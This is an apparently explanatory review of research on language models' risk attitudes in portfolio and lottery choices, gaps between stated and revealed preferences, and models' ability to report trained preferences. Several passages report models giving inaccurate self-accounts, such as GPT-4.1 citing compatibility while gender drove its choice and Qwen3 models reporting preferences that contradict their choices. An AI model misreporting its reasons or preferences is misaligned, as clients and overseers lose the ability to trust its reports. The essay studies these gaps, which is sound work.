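The models did best when the portfolios' contents determined which one was better. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability every time (monotonicity). When the experimenters changed one portfolio step by step from worse to better than a fixed alternative, the models' preference switched at some point (continuity). Cycles were rare. Buchanan and Foster checked whether a model that favoured a first portfolio over a second, and the second over a third, also favoured the first over the third. Eleven models did so at least 95.7% of the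 time. Buchanan and Foster's text gives 95.7% as the lowest rate for any model, but their table lists 85.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which means about one in seven of its chains formed a cycle.

The models did much worse when the menu changed in ways that shouldn't matter. If both labels describe the same portfolio, each should get half the probability, and a model that does this scores 1. Ten of the twelve scored below 0.3, and several scored almost zero, which means they nearly always gave the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm, because the client gets the same portfolio either way. But it shows that the size of the position bias varies between menus. Gemma 4's score implies an average gap of more than ten logits between identical portfolios, although the average position bias in its estimation menus was only about 0.6.

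The remaining test concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or the car, and then learns of a bus that is worse than both. She may ignore the bus, but its existence shouldn't make her favour the train over the car. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two, and measured how far the log odds between the original two moved. If the change is $D$, the score is

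$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

which is 1 when nothing changes. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. The higher score corresponds to a shift of about 0.16 logits, which would turn even odds into 54 to 46. The lower one corresponds to about 2.7 logits, which would turn them into 94 to 6. A fund provider could exploit this by adding a bad fund to the menu to make one of its other funds look better to the model.

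Llama's answers look stable in these scores partly because they are so close to random. The test measures shifts in logits, and Gemma's logits respond far more strongly overall. Dividing the shifts by each model's $\kappa$ converts them to points of return, roughly 1.8 for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, so the scores don't show that Llama's valuations are steadier than Gemma's.

| Model | $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant alternative |
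|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
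| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

### The same portfolios in other words

If $\beta$ describes an attitude to risk, it shouldn't depend on how the prompt presents the numbers. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven models with published weights the same menus in two other wordings. One replaced the sentences with a compact layout ("expected return = 6%; standard deviation = 15%"), and the other used slightly different verbs.

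All the $\beta$ values stayed positive, but some changed a great deal. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both new wordings, which is past the switch point in the example, so it would now lean slightly towards B. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 in the compact layout, which makes it almost risk-neutral. It was the second most cautious of the seven models in the original wording and the least cautious in the compact one. Other models barely changed, such as Gemma 4, which stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The two models that changed most also have the lowest $\kappa$, and because $\kappa$ is the denominator of $\beta$, a small change in their logits can change $\beta$ a lot. Gemma 4 and the Qwen models have something like a stable risk attitude in this task, but "risk-averse" describes Llama 3.1 8B's choices under only one prompt.

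Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before they chose. $\beta$ fell in Llama 3.1 8B (to 0.0050) and Ministral (to 0.0065) and rose in Gemma 2 9B (to 0.0097) and Qwen 3 8B (to 0.0039). $\kappa$ rose in all four, so their choices became more decisive. All four models stayed risk-averse, and the gap between the most and least cautious narrowed a little.

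### Models trained to reason

Developers now train many models on problems with checkable answers, particularly in mathematics, and these models write long chains of reasoning without being asked. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared these reasoning models with ordinary conversational ones. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two lotteries, built from three basic pairs. They varied the order of the lotteries, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and gave each model every version ten times. Their benchmark was an imaginary chooser who always takes the lottery with the higher expected payoff.

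The reasoning models behaved much like the expected-payoff chooser. Across all versions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with its choices at between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. The order of the options and the switch from gains to losses hardly affected the leading reasoning models, but both strongly affected the conversational ones. People resembled neither group, and their choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-payoff chooser's, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from expected value.

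Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training causes the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like a conversational model, whereas the version Alibaba trained for mathematics behaves like a reasoning model. Prompting had a weaker effect. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value but, oddly, asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back.

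Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, for example fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing. This is closer to what an investor sees, since no fund publishes its true probabilities. All the leading models moved away from expected value, the reasoning models modestly and the conversational ones a lot. Open reasoning models also moved a lot. A model given past outcomes has to estimate the odds before choosing, so some of this shift may come from its estimates rather than its attitude to risk.

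The results seem to conflict with Buchanan and Foster's finding that every model is risk-averse, but the two papers mostly cover different models and questions. A lottery with stated payoffs looks like an exercise in calculating expected value, whereas a portfolio choice looks like a request for financial judgement, where a higher expected return isn't automatically the right answer. Neither paper shows how a current reasoning model would choose from Buchanan and Foster's menus.

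### Gains and losses

People's choices between lotteries often depend on whether they see an outcome as a gain or a loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this in prospect theory in 1979. In a common version, the value of gaining or losing an amount $x$ is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, each extra pound gained or lost counts for less than the one before. This makes a chooser cautious about gains and readier to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and when it is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. The number $\gamma$ describes how a chooser distorts probabilities, and when it is below 1, small chances count for more than they should. The classic estimates for people are 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$.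 Someone with these values would refuse a coin toss on which she could lose £10 unless she could win about £25.

Two papers from August 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether this theory fits language models. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a series of lotteries that economists had designed to measure all three numbers in people. They accepted a fit only if its average error was at most 20 percentage points and it improved on random guessing by a minimum amount. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both requirements. In the other five models, $\alpha$ was between 0.43 and 0.60, which suggests risk aversion over gains, but $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, which would mean that losses carry almost no weight in one model and four times the weight of gains in another.

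They then replaced the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" and "doubtful". To match each word to a probability, they had the model choose between a prize described with the word and the same prize with a stated probability, and looked for the probability at which it picked each half the time. Even with words matched this way, the fitted numbers changed. The approach is sensible, but a word whose meaning depends on context may mean something different in another lottery, so this change too could come from beliefs.

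In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) concluded that prospect theory emerges in language models. He wrote stories in which a decision-maker has three options with equal expected values, and gave five models a gain version and a loss version of each. In one story, a coach has two minutes left in a championship game. The models took the safe option 88.8% of the time when the game was tied, and the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. Stories about territorial and naval disputes produced a weaker effect in the same direction. In a story about changing careers, the effect reversed, and the models took the safe option 87.2% of the time in the loss version but only 41.6% in the gain version. A story about a business merger produced almost no effect, and no model ever took the riskiest option. The framing effect disappeared when Payne gave two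 of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form.

The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested whether one set of numbers fits a model's choices between lotteries, and Payne tested whether models gamble more when a story describes losses. Payne's results don't show loss aversion in the sense of $\lambda$, because no option in his stories combines a gain with a loss.

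The coach's choices may not show an attitude to risk. The options have equal expected values in points, but a coach wants to win. In the tied game, the safe option guarantees a lead of half a point, while the riskiest one produces a lead only a quarter of the time. With two minutes left, a coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe, whatever his general attitude to risk. A team that is far behind has little to lose by attacking. The models may have learned these strategies from sports reporting, and following them would produce the same pattern that prospect theory predicts.

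### How far can we trust the fitted numbers?

Another problem is that the estimates depend heavily on which version of the model is fitted. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to their data. For people, the first gave an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.04 and a $\gamma$ of 0.13, which would make them extremely risk-averse and badly wrong about probabilities. The second, which allowed people to be less decisive about losses than about gains, gave 0.87 and 0.79 from the same choices. The two versions fitted about equally well.

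The same difficulty arises with the reasoning models. In the second version, GPT-5.1 had an estimated exponent of 0.87, which means mild risk aversion, and Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, had one of 1.33, which means risk seeking. Both fits predicted the model's choices almost perfectly. But if a model always picks the same lottery from each pair, many different exponents can fit its choices, and three pairs do little to narrow them down. Ge and colleagues advise interpreting these numbers with caution.

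Wang, Lin and colleagues' estimates have a different weakness: they could make a noisy model look risk-averse. Their formula for the probability of a choice has no counterpart to $\kappa$, so it doesn't measure noise separately. Lowering the exponent shrinks the differences between large payoffs, which brings the predicted choices closer to a coin toss, so a noisy model could get a low exponent. Wang, Lin and colleagues also told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values. The results are evidence about the models' other habits, but the instruction rules out the behaviour that Ge and colleagues found typical of reasoning models.

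### Small bets

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports choices from nine newer and older models. In each trial, a model chose between a sure amount and a coin toss, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Some tosses involved only gains, some only losses, and some mixed a gain with a loss. Estimates of the loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ ran from 0.88 to 1.59. If every pound counts equally, a model with the highest estimate would accept a coin toss that risks £10 only if it could win at least £15.90, while a model with the lowest would accept a possible win of £8.80. Most people would require considerably more than either amount. Full prospect theory or a simpler version of it fitted best for eight of the nine models, so a good fit to the theory doesn't imply much loss aversion.

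The raw choices are more informative than the fits. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the coin toss in at least 94.3% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10.0% when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, all the models except GPT-4o mini took it in only 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. In a second experiment, about buying shares, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also followed expected value almost perfectly in most conditions, and declined to buy when buying and not buying had the same expected value.

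A model that chooses the option with the higher expected value, and takes the safe one only to break a tie, is not risk-averse in the usual sense, because it gives up no expected value by doing so. In the trials without a tie, these five models gave up very little expected value.

Buchanan and Foster also tested GPT-4o mini. In their portfolio task it was risk-averse and its choices never formed a cycle. In Marks and Vollberg's task it took the coin toss in 53.6% of trials in which the toss had the lower expected value, and in 56.6% of trials in which the expected values were equal. A risk-averse agent would not take the toss this often. Either the model's risk attitude doesn't carry over from portfolios to coin tosses, or the model handles coin tosses so badly that its choices don't reveal one.

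### One attitude across three jobs

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, make the strongest case that a model's risk attitude carries over from one task to another. They point out that a model may act boldly because it accepts danger or because it hasn't noticed any. To separate the two, they had each model rate the danger of a situation from 0 to 100 as well as act on it. The models steered a simulated drone through obstacles in a hidden wind, assigned patients to one of five levels of urgency, and divided money between assets of low, medium and high volatility. Six models did each task 100 times, and 100 people did all three.

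The researchers sorted the actions into five grades from cautious to aggressive and fitted a curve of the expected grade against the danger rating. They measured risk attitude by the curve's average height. A model with a higher curve acts more aggressively at the same rated danger. They also measured the slope, which shows how much a model's behaviour changes as the danger rises.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as it was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is only 0.33. The agreement among the other five is unlikely to be luck, even though Grok was excluded after seeing the results. If the rankings were random, the chance of finding any model whose removal left the other five in the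 same order in all three tasks would be less than 1 in 2,000. The slopes were not consistent across tasks, and a model that responded sharply to danger in one could respond weakly in another.

However, the consistency may come from how the models rate danger. Suppose two models always act alike, but one rates every situation 20 points more dangerous than the other. At any given rating, the model with the higher ratings is facing a milder situation, so it acts more boldly and gets a higher curve. If it rates danger this way in all three tasks, it will look consistently more aggressive. Sun and colleagues' method assumes that the number a model reports is the danger it acts on. One could check this by comparing the models' actions in identical situations, without using their ratings.

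The models' ranking by risk-taking could also stay the same while every model's behaviour changed a lot. For example, all of them could take more risks with money than with patients. Sun and colleagues found that the models cover a much narrower range of risk-taking than people do, and suggest that training towards an average of human feedback may be the reason. But six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution.

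### Taste, advice or arithmetic?

A model's cautious choices have at least three possible explanations. The model may prefer safer options, it may have learned what prudent people advise, or it may be miscalculating expected value.

If models prefer safety, they should accept lower expected returns to get it, whatever the task or wording and whoever owns the money. The risk aversion of all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models supports this, as does the stable order in Sun and colleagues' tasks. The coin tosses are only weak evidence against it, because someone who is cautious with a year's savings can sensibly be almost neutral about £12, since losing that little changes nothing else in her life. It is harder to explain why Llama 3.1 8B loses nearly all its caution when the same portfolios appear in a more compact layout.

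If models have learned a norm of prudent advice, they should be cautious where people usually recommend caution and bold where people usually recommend boldness. This fits Payne's results better than a general taste for or against risk does. His models avoided the riskiest option in a merger, attacked when a team was behind, and showed no framing effect once he removed the story. Such a norm would also explain why models are more cautious when asked to choose a portfolio than when given a bare lottery. But one can invent a suitable norm for almost any result. A fair test would be to ask people beforehand what a good adviser would do in each situation, and then see whether the model's picks match their answers when the client is a pensioner, a young professional or a venture fund. Testing base models would also help, because all of Buchanan and Foster's models had been through post-training,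 which might have taught them to advise like a careful assistant.

Expected value with mistakes describes the reasoning models well in simple lotteries. But random mistakes can't explain Buchanan and Foster's results. Random mistakes make choices noisier, which lowers $\kappa$, but they push a model towards risk as often as away from it, so $\beta$ should be around zero. They would also produce an even split in ties, but most models take the sure amount.

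A systematic mistake or a textbook rule could explain the choices better. For example, a model might divide each portfolio's expected return by its standard deviation and pick the one with the higher ratio. In the example above, the ratio is 0.40 for A and 0.33 for B, so the model would pick A and look risk-averse. One could test this by offering the model a choice between A and a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, which has the same ratio as A. A model that follows the rule should be indifferent, whereas Buchanan and Foster's formula predicts that Qwen 3 8B would pick the riskier portfolio 75% of the time.

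The readings probably apply to different cases. Models that have learned to calculate do so when a prompt looks like a calculation, and take the safe option when neither option comes out ahead. When a prompt describes a familiar human situation, they lean towards what people typically do or recommend in it. The evidence for a general preference for safety is weaker, although such a preference would explain why Gemma 4's choices stay steady across wordings.

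None of these models received the returns or the winnings. Economists usually explain a person's risk aversion by saying that an extra dollar matters less to her the more money she has. Losing $10,000 may leave her unable to pay the rent, while gaining $10,000 pays for a better holiday. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which has no rent to pay and no savings for the payoff to add to. Hypothetical payoffs can't show that a model dislikes risk to anything of its own, but they can still show how it trades return against risk, which is what a client needs to know, since she would bear the risk.

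Testing a language model's risk attitude requires a gamble over something that actually happens to the model, such as the number of chores it has to do. For example, it could choose between converting eight temperatures for certain and tossing a coin to decide whether it converts two or twelve, which averages seven. It would then have to do the work. If the model otherwise avoids work and treats each conversion as equally undesirable, but still reliably chooses the eight, it is accepting an extra conversion on average to avoid uncertainty.

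## Does a model choose as it says it would?

A client who wants to know how an assistant will handle her money could ask it. If it says it favours caution, that is its stated preference, but she still needs to know whether its choices will match. Economists distrust such answers from people, who often describe their ideals or say what sounds good. A model's answer can mislead for another reason, because post-training may shape what the model says about itself separately from what it picks.

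### General principles and particular cases

For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other matters. One asks whether employers should pay people according to what they contribute. They put each question to each model in its original wording and in ten paraphrases, and counted the answer the model gave to more than half of the eleven versions as its stated principle. They then wrote 124 concrete situations, each with two options that matched competing principles. Within a set of situations, they changed one factor at a time, such as a probability, the decision-maker's role or the gender of a name. In one risk scenario, the model chooses between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. Another version adds that most players took the gamble.

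Their simpler measure, the deviation, is the difference between two shares. If a model supports pay by contribution in 9 of the 11 general questions (82%) and picks the matching option in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), the deviation is 0.32. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On risk, the average was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini. For one of the six risk questions, GPT-4.1 stated the same principle every time and never followed it in the scenarios, giving a deviation of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

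The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they calculate as

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i q_i \log_{10}\frac{q_i}{p_i + 0.001}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of general answers that support principle $i$ and $q_i$ is its share in the scenarios. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. The measure can't show this, because it uses only the models' answers. It also depends heavily on whether the general answers were unanimous. Suppose the scenarios split evenly between the two principles. If 10 of the 11 general answers support one principle, the divergence is 0.24, but if all 11 do, it is 1.20. The answer to one paraphrase makes a fivefold difference.

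Some of the deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable, but would not let a car swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, though a person could accept the first trade and reject the second. In the $50 example, both options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral chooser could take either. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which is about other people's preferences rather than the model's. The gap of 0.37 therefore includes both real inconsistencies and cases that the general statement didn't settle.

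The scenarios are also hypothetical. Gu and colleagues call the model's picks revealed preferences, but the picks don't steer a real car or give anyone a real $50. The study measured the difference between stated preferences and hypothetical choices. That difference could be larger or smaller if the pick determined which task the model had to do.

In Gu and colleagues' most convincing case, GPT-4.1 answered as Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and preferred a very attractive partner to one who earned $20,000 more. Answering as Kate, with the same looks and income, it preferred the higher earner. Only the gender of the characters had changed, but when the researchers asked for a reason, GPT-4.1 cited compatibility and did not mention gender. So even a model's explanation of a single choice can leave out the factor that changed it.

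### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

Gu and colleagues had to drop Claude because it wouldn't commit to a principle. *Mind the Gap* examines what happens when models are allowed not to commit. It compares two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. For the first, the stated ranking, models said which of two values should generally take priority. For the second, they chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one, and Elo ratings turned these results into a ranking. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

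When models had to choose in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their answers to the two varied widely from model to model. Adding "equal" and "it depends" as options in the general questions raised the correlation, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas offered these options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models.

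Both results make sense because the researchers discarded neutral answers before building the rankings. Suppose a model puts truthfulness far above creativity but leans only slightly towards privacy over justice. If it has to choose between privacy and justice, its answer may depend on the wording, which adds noise to the stated ranking. With a neutral option, the model can skip that comparison, so the stated ranking rests on clearer cases. The researchers can still compare that ranking with one built from 3,000 forced picks. But many models take the neutral option in most dilemmas when they can. If a model does so 98% of the time, only 60 picks remain, all from unusual dilemmas, and a ranking of 16 values based on them will be mostly noise.

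The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that the models contradict their statements. A model that answers "equal" both in general and in the dilemma is consistent, but the correlation leaves this consistency out. The higher correlations also call for some caution, because a value with only one decisive comparison left has a win rate of 100% if it wins that comparison. The stated ranking thus partly reflects which comparisons remain.

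Neutral answers are also poor evidence of indifference. An adviser who says that the choice between two portfolios depends on the client's age may have a firm preference for every client. The models' forced picks were also often related to their stated rankings, including in models that would have answered many of the dilemmas neutrally. If the models were indifferent, the picks and rankings should have been unrelated. The neutral answers therefore seem to reflect weak or conditional preferences, or a trained habit of not committing.

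*Mind the Gap* also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in the system prompt and telling the model to follow it in strict order. This didn't work reliably, and the correlation fell in the Claude models. Either the stated ranking is not the rule these models use in dilemmas, or a strict order of 16 values is hard to apply when several of them support each action.

### Questionnaires and everyday dilemmas

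In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models and 47 Americans chose in line with the values they reported. Both groups filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how closely they resembled 40 short portraits of people with different values. They also chose among four actions in dilemmas taken from Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 had written the actions so that each expressed a different one of ten values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is based on only ten points, one per value. Chance often produces a correlation of 0.32 with so few points, so the gap between the two figures is little evidence that models and people differ.

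The weak link doesn't seem to arise because models don't know which action expresses which value. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that expressed a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. However, the picks may not measure values well. In one dilemma, a mother is upset that her former partner wants to introduce their son to his new girlfriend without asking her. She could insist on her rights as a parent, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, or remind him of family traditions. Someone who cares a great deal about tradition might still propose the meeting because it is the best advice. If most dilemmas have one clearly sensible action, people and models with different values will pick the same actions. This would explain why the picks of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, and why the models' average picks correlated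 at 0.99 with people's.

The questionnaire scores were also less stable than the picks. Across five wordings of the instructions, the models' questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the picks.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, report what looks like a larger gap. They combined 56 values with 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. Seven models stated whether they agreed with each value in each setting, then chose between an action written to express it and one written to reject it. The models' F1 scores, the main measure, ranged from 0.179 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 0.564 (GPT-4o mini), where 1 is a perfect match between statements and actions. But the statement and the action conflicted in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

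The formula explains the difference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2n_{DD}}{2n_{DD} + n_{AD} + n_{DA}}$$

Here $n_{DD}$ is the number of pairs in which the model rejected the value both times, and $n_{AD}$ and $n_{DA}$ count the two kinds of mismatch. The formula leaves out the thousands of pairs in which the model endorsed the value both times. So a model that endorsed every value and always chose the matching action would have an undefined F1 score, even though it was perfectly consistent.

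The share of matching pairs overstates the agreement, though. Most answers endorse the value, so even unrelated statements and actions would often match. Based on the F1 scores and mismatch counts, unrelated answers would match about 71% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with actual rates of 85% and 81%. GPT-4o mini's statements therefore help predict its choices, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's barely do. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value in general terms and then chose the action that expressed it.

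Some of these mismatches are also debatable. In one, a model rejected "social power" at work but chose an action in which a team leader delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A person can dislike domination and still think a team leader should set deadlines.

### Can a model report what training taught it?

In all of these studies, the researchers had to infer the model's preference from its picks, and general values were only loosely linked to particular picks. Betley and colleagues avoided this problem in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by training a preference into the model. They fine-tuned (further trained) models on examples of risky or cautious choices that never described the chooser as risk-seeking or risk-averse. In new conversations without these examples, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

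Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They asked it, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and to rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). After training, all its answers to the test questions matched the choices it had been trained to make, even when the training had changed only one layer of the network. A steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, had the same effect without changing the weights. They found one such vector by searching for whatever made the trained choices more likely, and it also made the model describe itself as risk-seeking.

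One change in the network produced both the choices and the self-description, so the description is not true by accident. But the model doesn't have to examine its choices to get the answer right. The vector may simply make it favour anything associated with risk, including the word "risk" in reply to the question. Asking the same model about other people would help test this. If it also describes cautious pensioners as risk-seeking, its answer is not specifically about itself. The effect is also narrow, since vectors for risky choices hardly changed what a model said about the security of its code, and vectors for insecure code hardly changed what it said about risk.

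A one-word answer about risk is also easy to get right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for much more detail. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, always chooses between flats. Each option has five attributes, and each chooser has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A flat that scores 0.9 on height and 0.5 on area, on scales from 0 to 1, gets 72 − 20 = 52 points from these two attributes. One that scores 0.4 and 0.2 gets 32 − 8 = 24, so he chooses the first if the other three attributes are equal. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on 50 choices by each chooser and never saw the weights.

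Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices, and used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

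The controls are good. The models couldn't have used common sense to guess that Macbeth likes small flats with high ceilings, because the weights are random. They also couldn't have read the weights off their earlier choices, because the conversation contained none. Without the training, the original models' answers to the same questions correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' reports are still far from complete. Their correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Some of the shortfall may come from the estimates, which rest on 50 choices per chooser.

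Further training made the reports more accurate. After the models practised reporting accurately on half of the choosers, their reports on the other half correlated with the learned weights at 0.74 and 0.75. The correlation also rose for new choosers whose preferences the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80. The models were reporting the preferences of choosers such as Macbeth, which were not obviously their own, but the result shows that a model's reports about a preference can correlate with the weights behind a choice.

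### When the reports go wrong

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Models of every size learned the choices well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

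The largest model's choices followed a clear preference well before it could describe that preference. At one point in training, its learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its weights.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preference's location in the network explains this. They trained one new chooser at a time on top of each of the two versions, 32 pairs in all, and estimated which parts of the new training mattered most for choices and for reports. On top of the later version, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38 of 64. On top of the earlier version, reports still relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. If the part of the network that produces reports can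 only use information from earlier layers, a preference stored in later layers will affect choices without reaching the reports. A test on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. Its reports were inaccurate when they trained all 40 layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

The patterns for choosing and reporting were more similar in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, with an average of 0.08. Measuring this similarity could one day help to check reports that nobody can compare with choices. But all the accurate reporters shared one underlying version of the model and all the inaccurate ones shared the other, so the 32 pairs are not 32 independent tests. Some of the difference in similarity may come from differences between those two versions.

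A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard type of network) because training taught it to. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but repeat that team's caveat that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged self-access as mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but in another study, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

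Whether an accurate report is introspective matters to the client once the assistant changes, though it may not before then. For example, if an operator adds an instruction to be careful with pensioners' savings, the assistant's picks may shift. A report that depends on the same internal states as the picks should shift with them, but a stored self-description could stay the same and no longer match them.

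### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a model says that it favours caution, then picks the riskier of two portfolios for seven more points of expected return. A fairly cautious investor might do the same, so the model's statement and its choice may reflect the same policy. The client could check by asking how much extra return the model would need to take the riskier portfolio. If it says five points, its choice is consistent with that answer.

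If a model's stated minimum for taking the riskier portfolio is ten points, but it takes that portfolio for seven whatever the order and wording, it has misreported a stable preference. The earlier version of Qwen3 32B shows that this can happen. If both the stated number and the choice change whenever the wording does, there may be no preference to report. Llama 3.1 8B comes close, since its caution nearly disappeared when the same portfolios appeared in a more compact layout.

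The model might also have two preferences. It might reliably recommend low-risk funds when it drafts an investment plan, and just as reliably choose the riskier portfolio from a menu. Its stated preference would then predict its plans, and its earlier menu choices would predict its later ones. Both are preferences in the thin sense of a ranking that predicts choices. An interpretationist might combine them into a single, more complicated preference, for caution in plans and return in menu choices, if that predicted the model's behaviour better.

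The first explanation, combined with some weak preferences, best fits the studies of values, because their general questions rarely determine which choice would be consistent. The experiments with trained weights are better evidence of false reports, because the statement and the choice concern the same five attributes.

People don't always choose as they say they would either. When a person says something is worth one amount to her but pays another, economists usually trust the payment, because it costs her money. The models in these studies pay nothing for their picks, so there is no similar reason to trust a model's pick over its statement.

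## Do a model's preferences show up in what it does?

Two experiments from 2026 did more than ask models to pick a lettered option. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the task they chose, and the models showed strong preferences among the tasks. Zhou and Ackerman offered seven models prizes for good writing, using outcomes that each model had ranked high or low, but the prizes made almost no difference to the writing.

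Both results can be true because ranking one outcome above another is different from being motivated to bring it about. A woman may always say she would rather her town's football club won than lost, but never buy a ticket. Her ranking predicts her answer in a survey, but not how she spends her Saturdays. If she worked overtime to help pay for a new striker, she would be motivated by the outcome. When we say that a person wants something, we usually expect her to act to bring it about, at least when the effort is small and she believes it will help. A utility function fitted to choices records only the ranking.

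### Short lists and long lists

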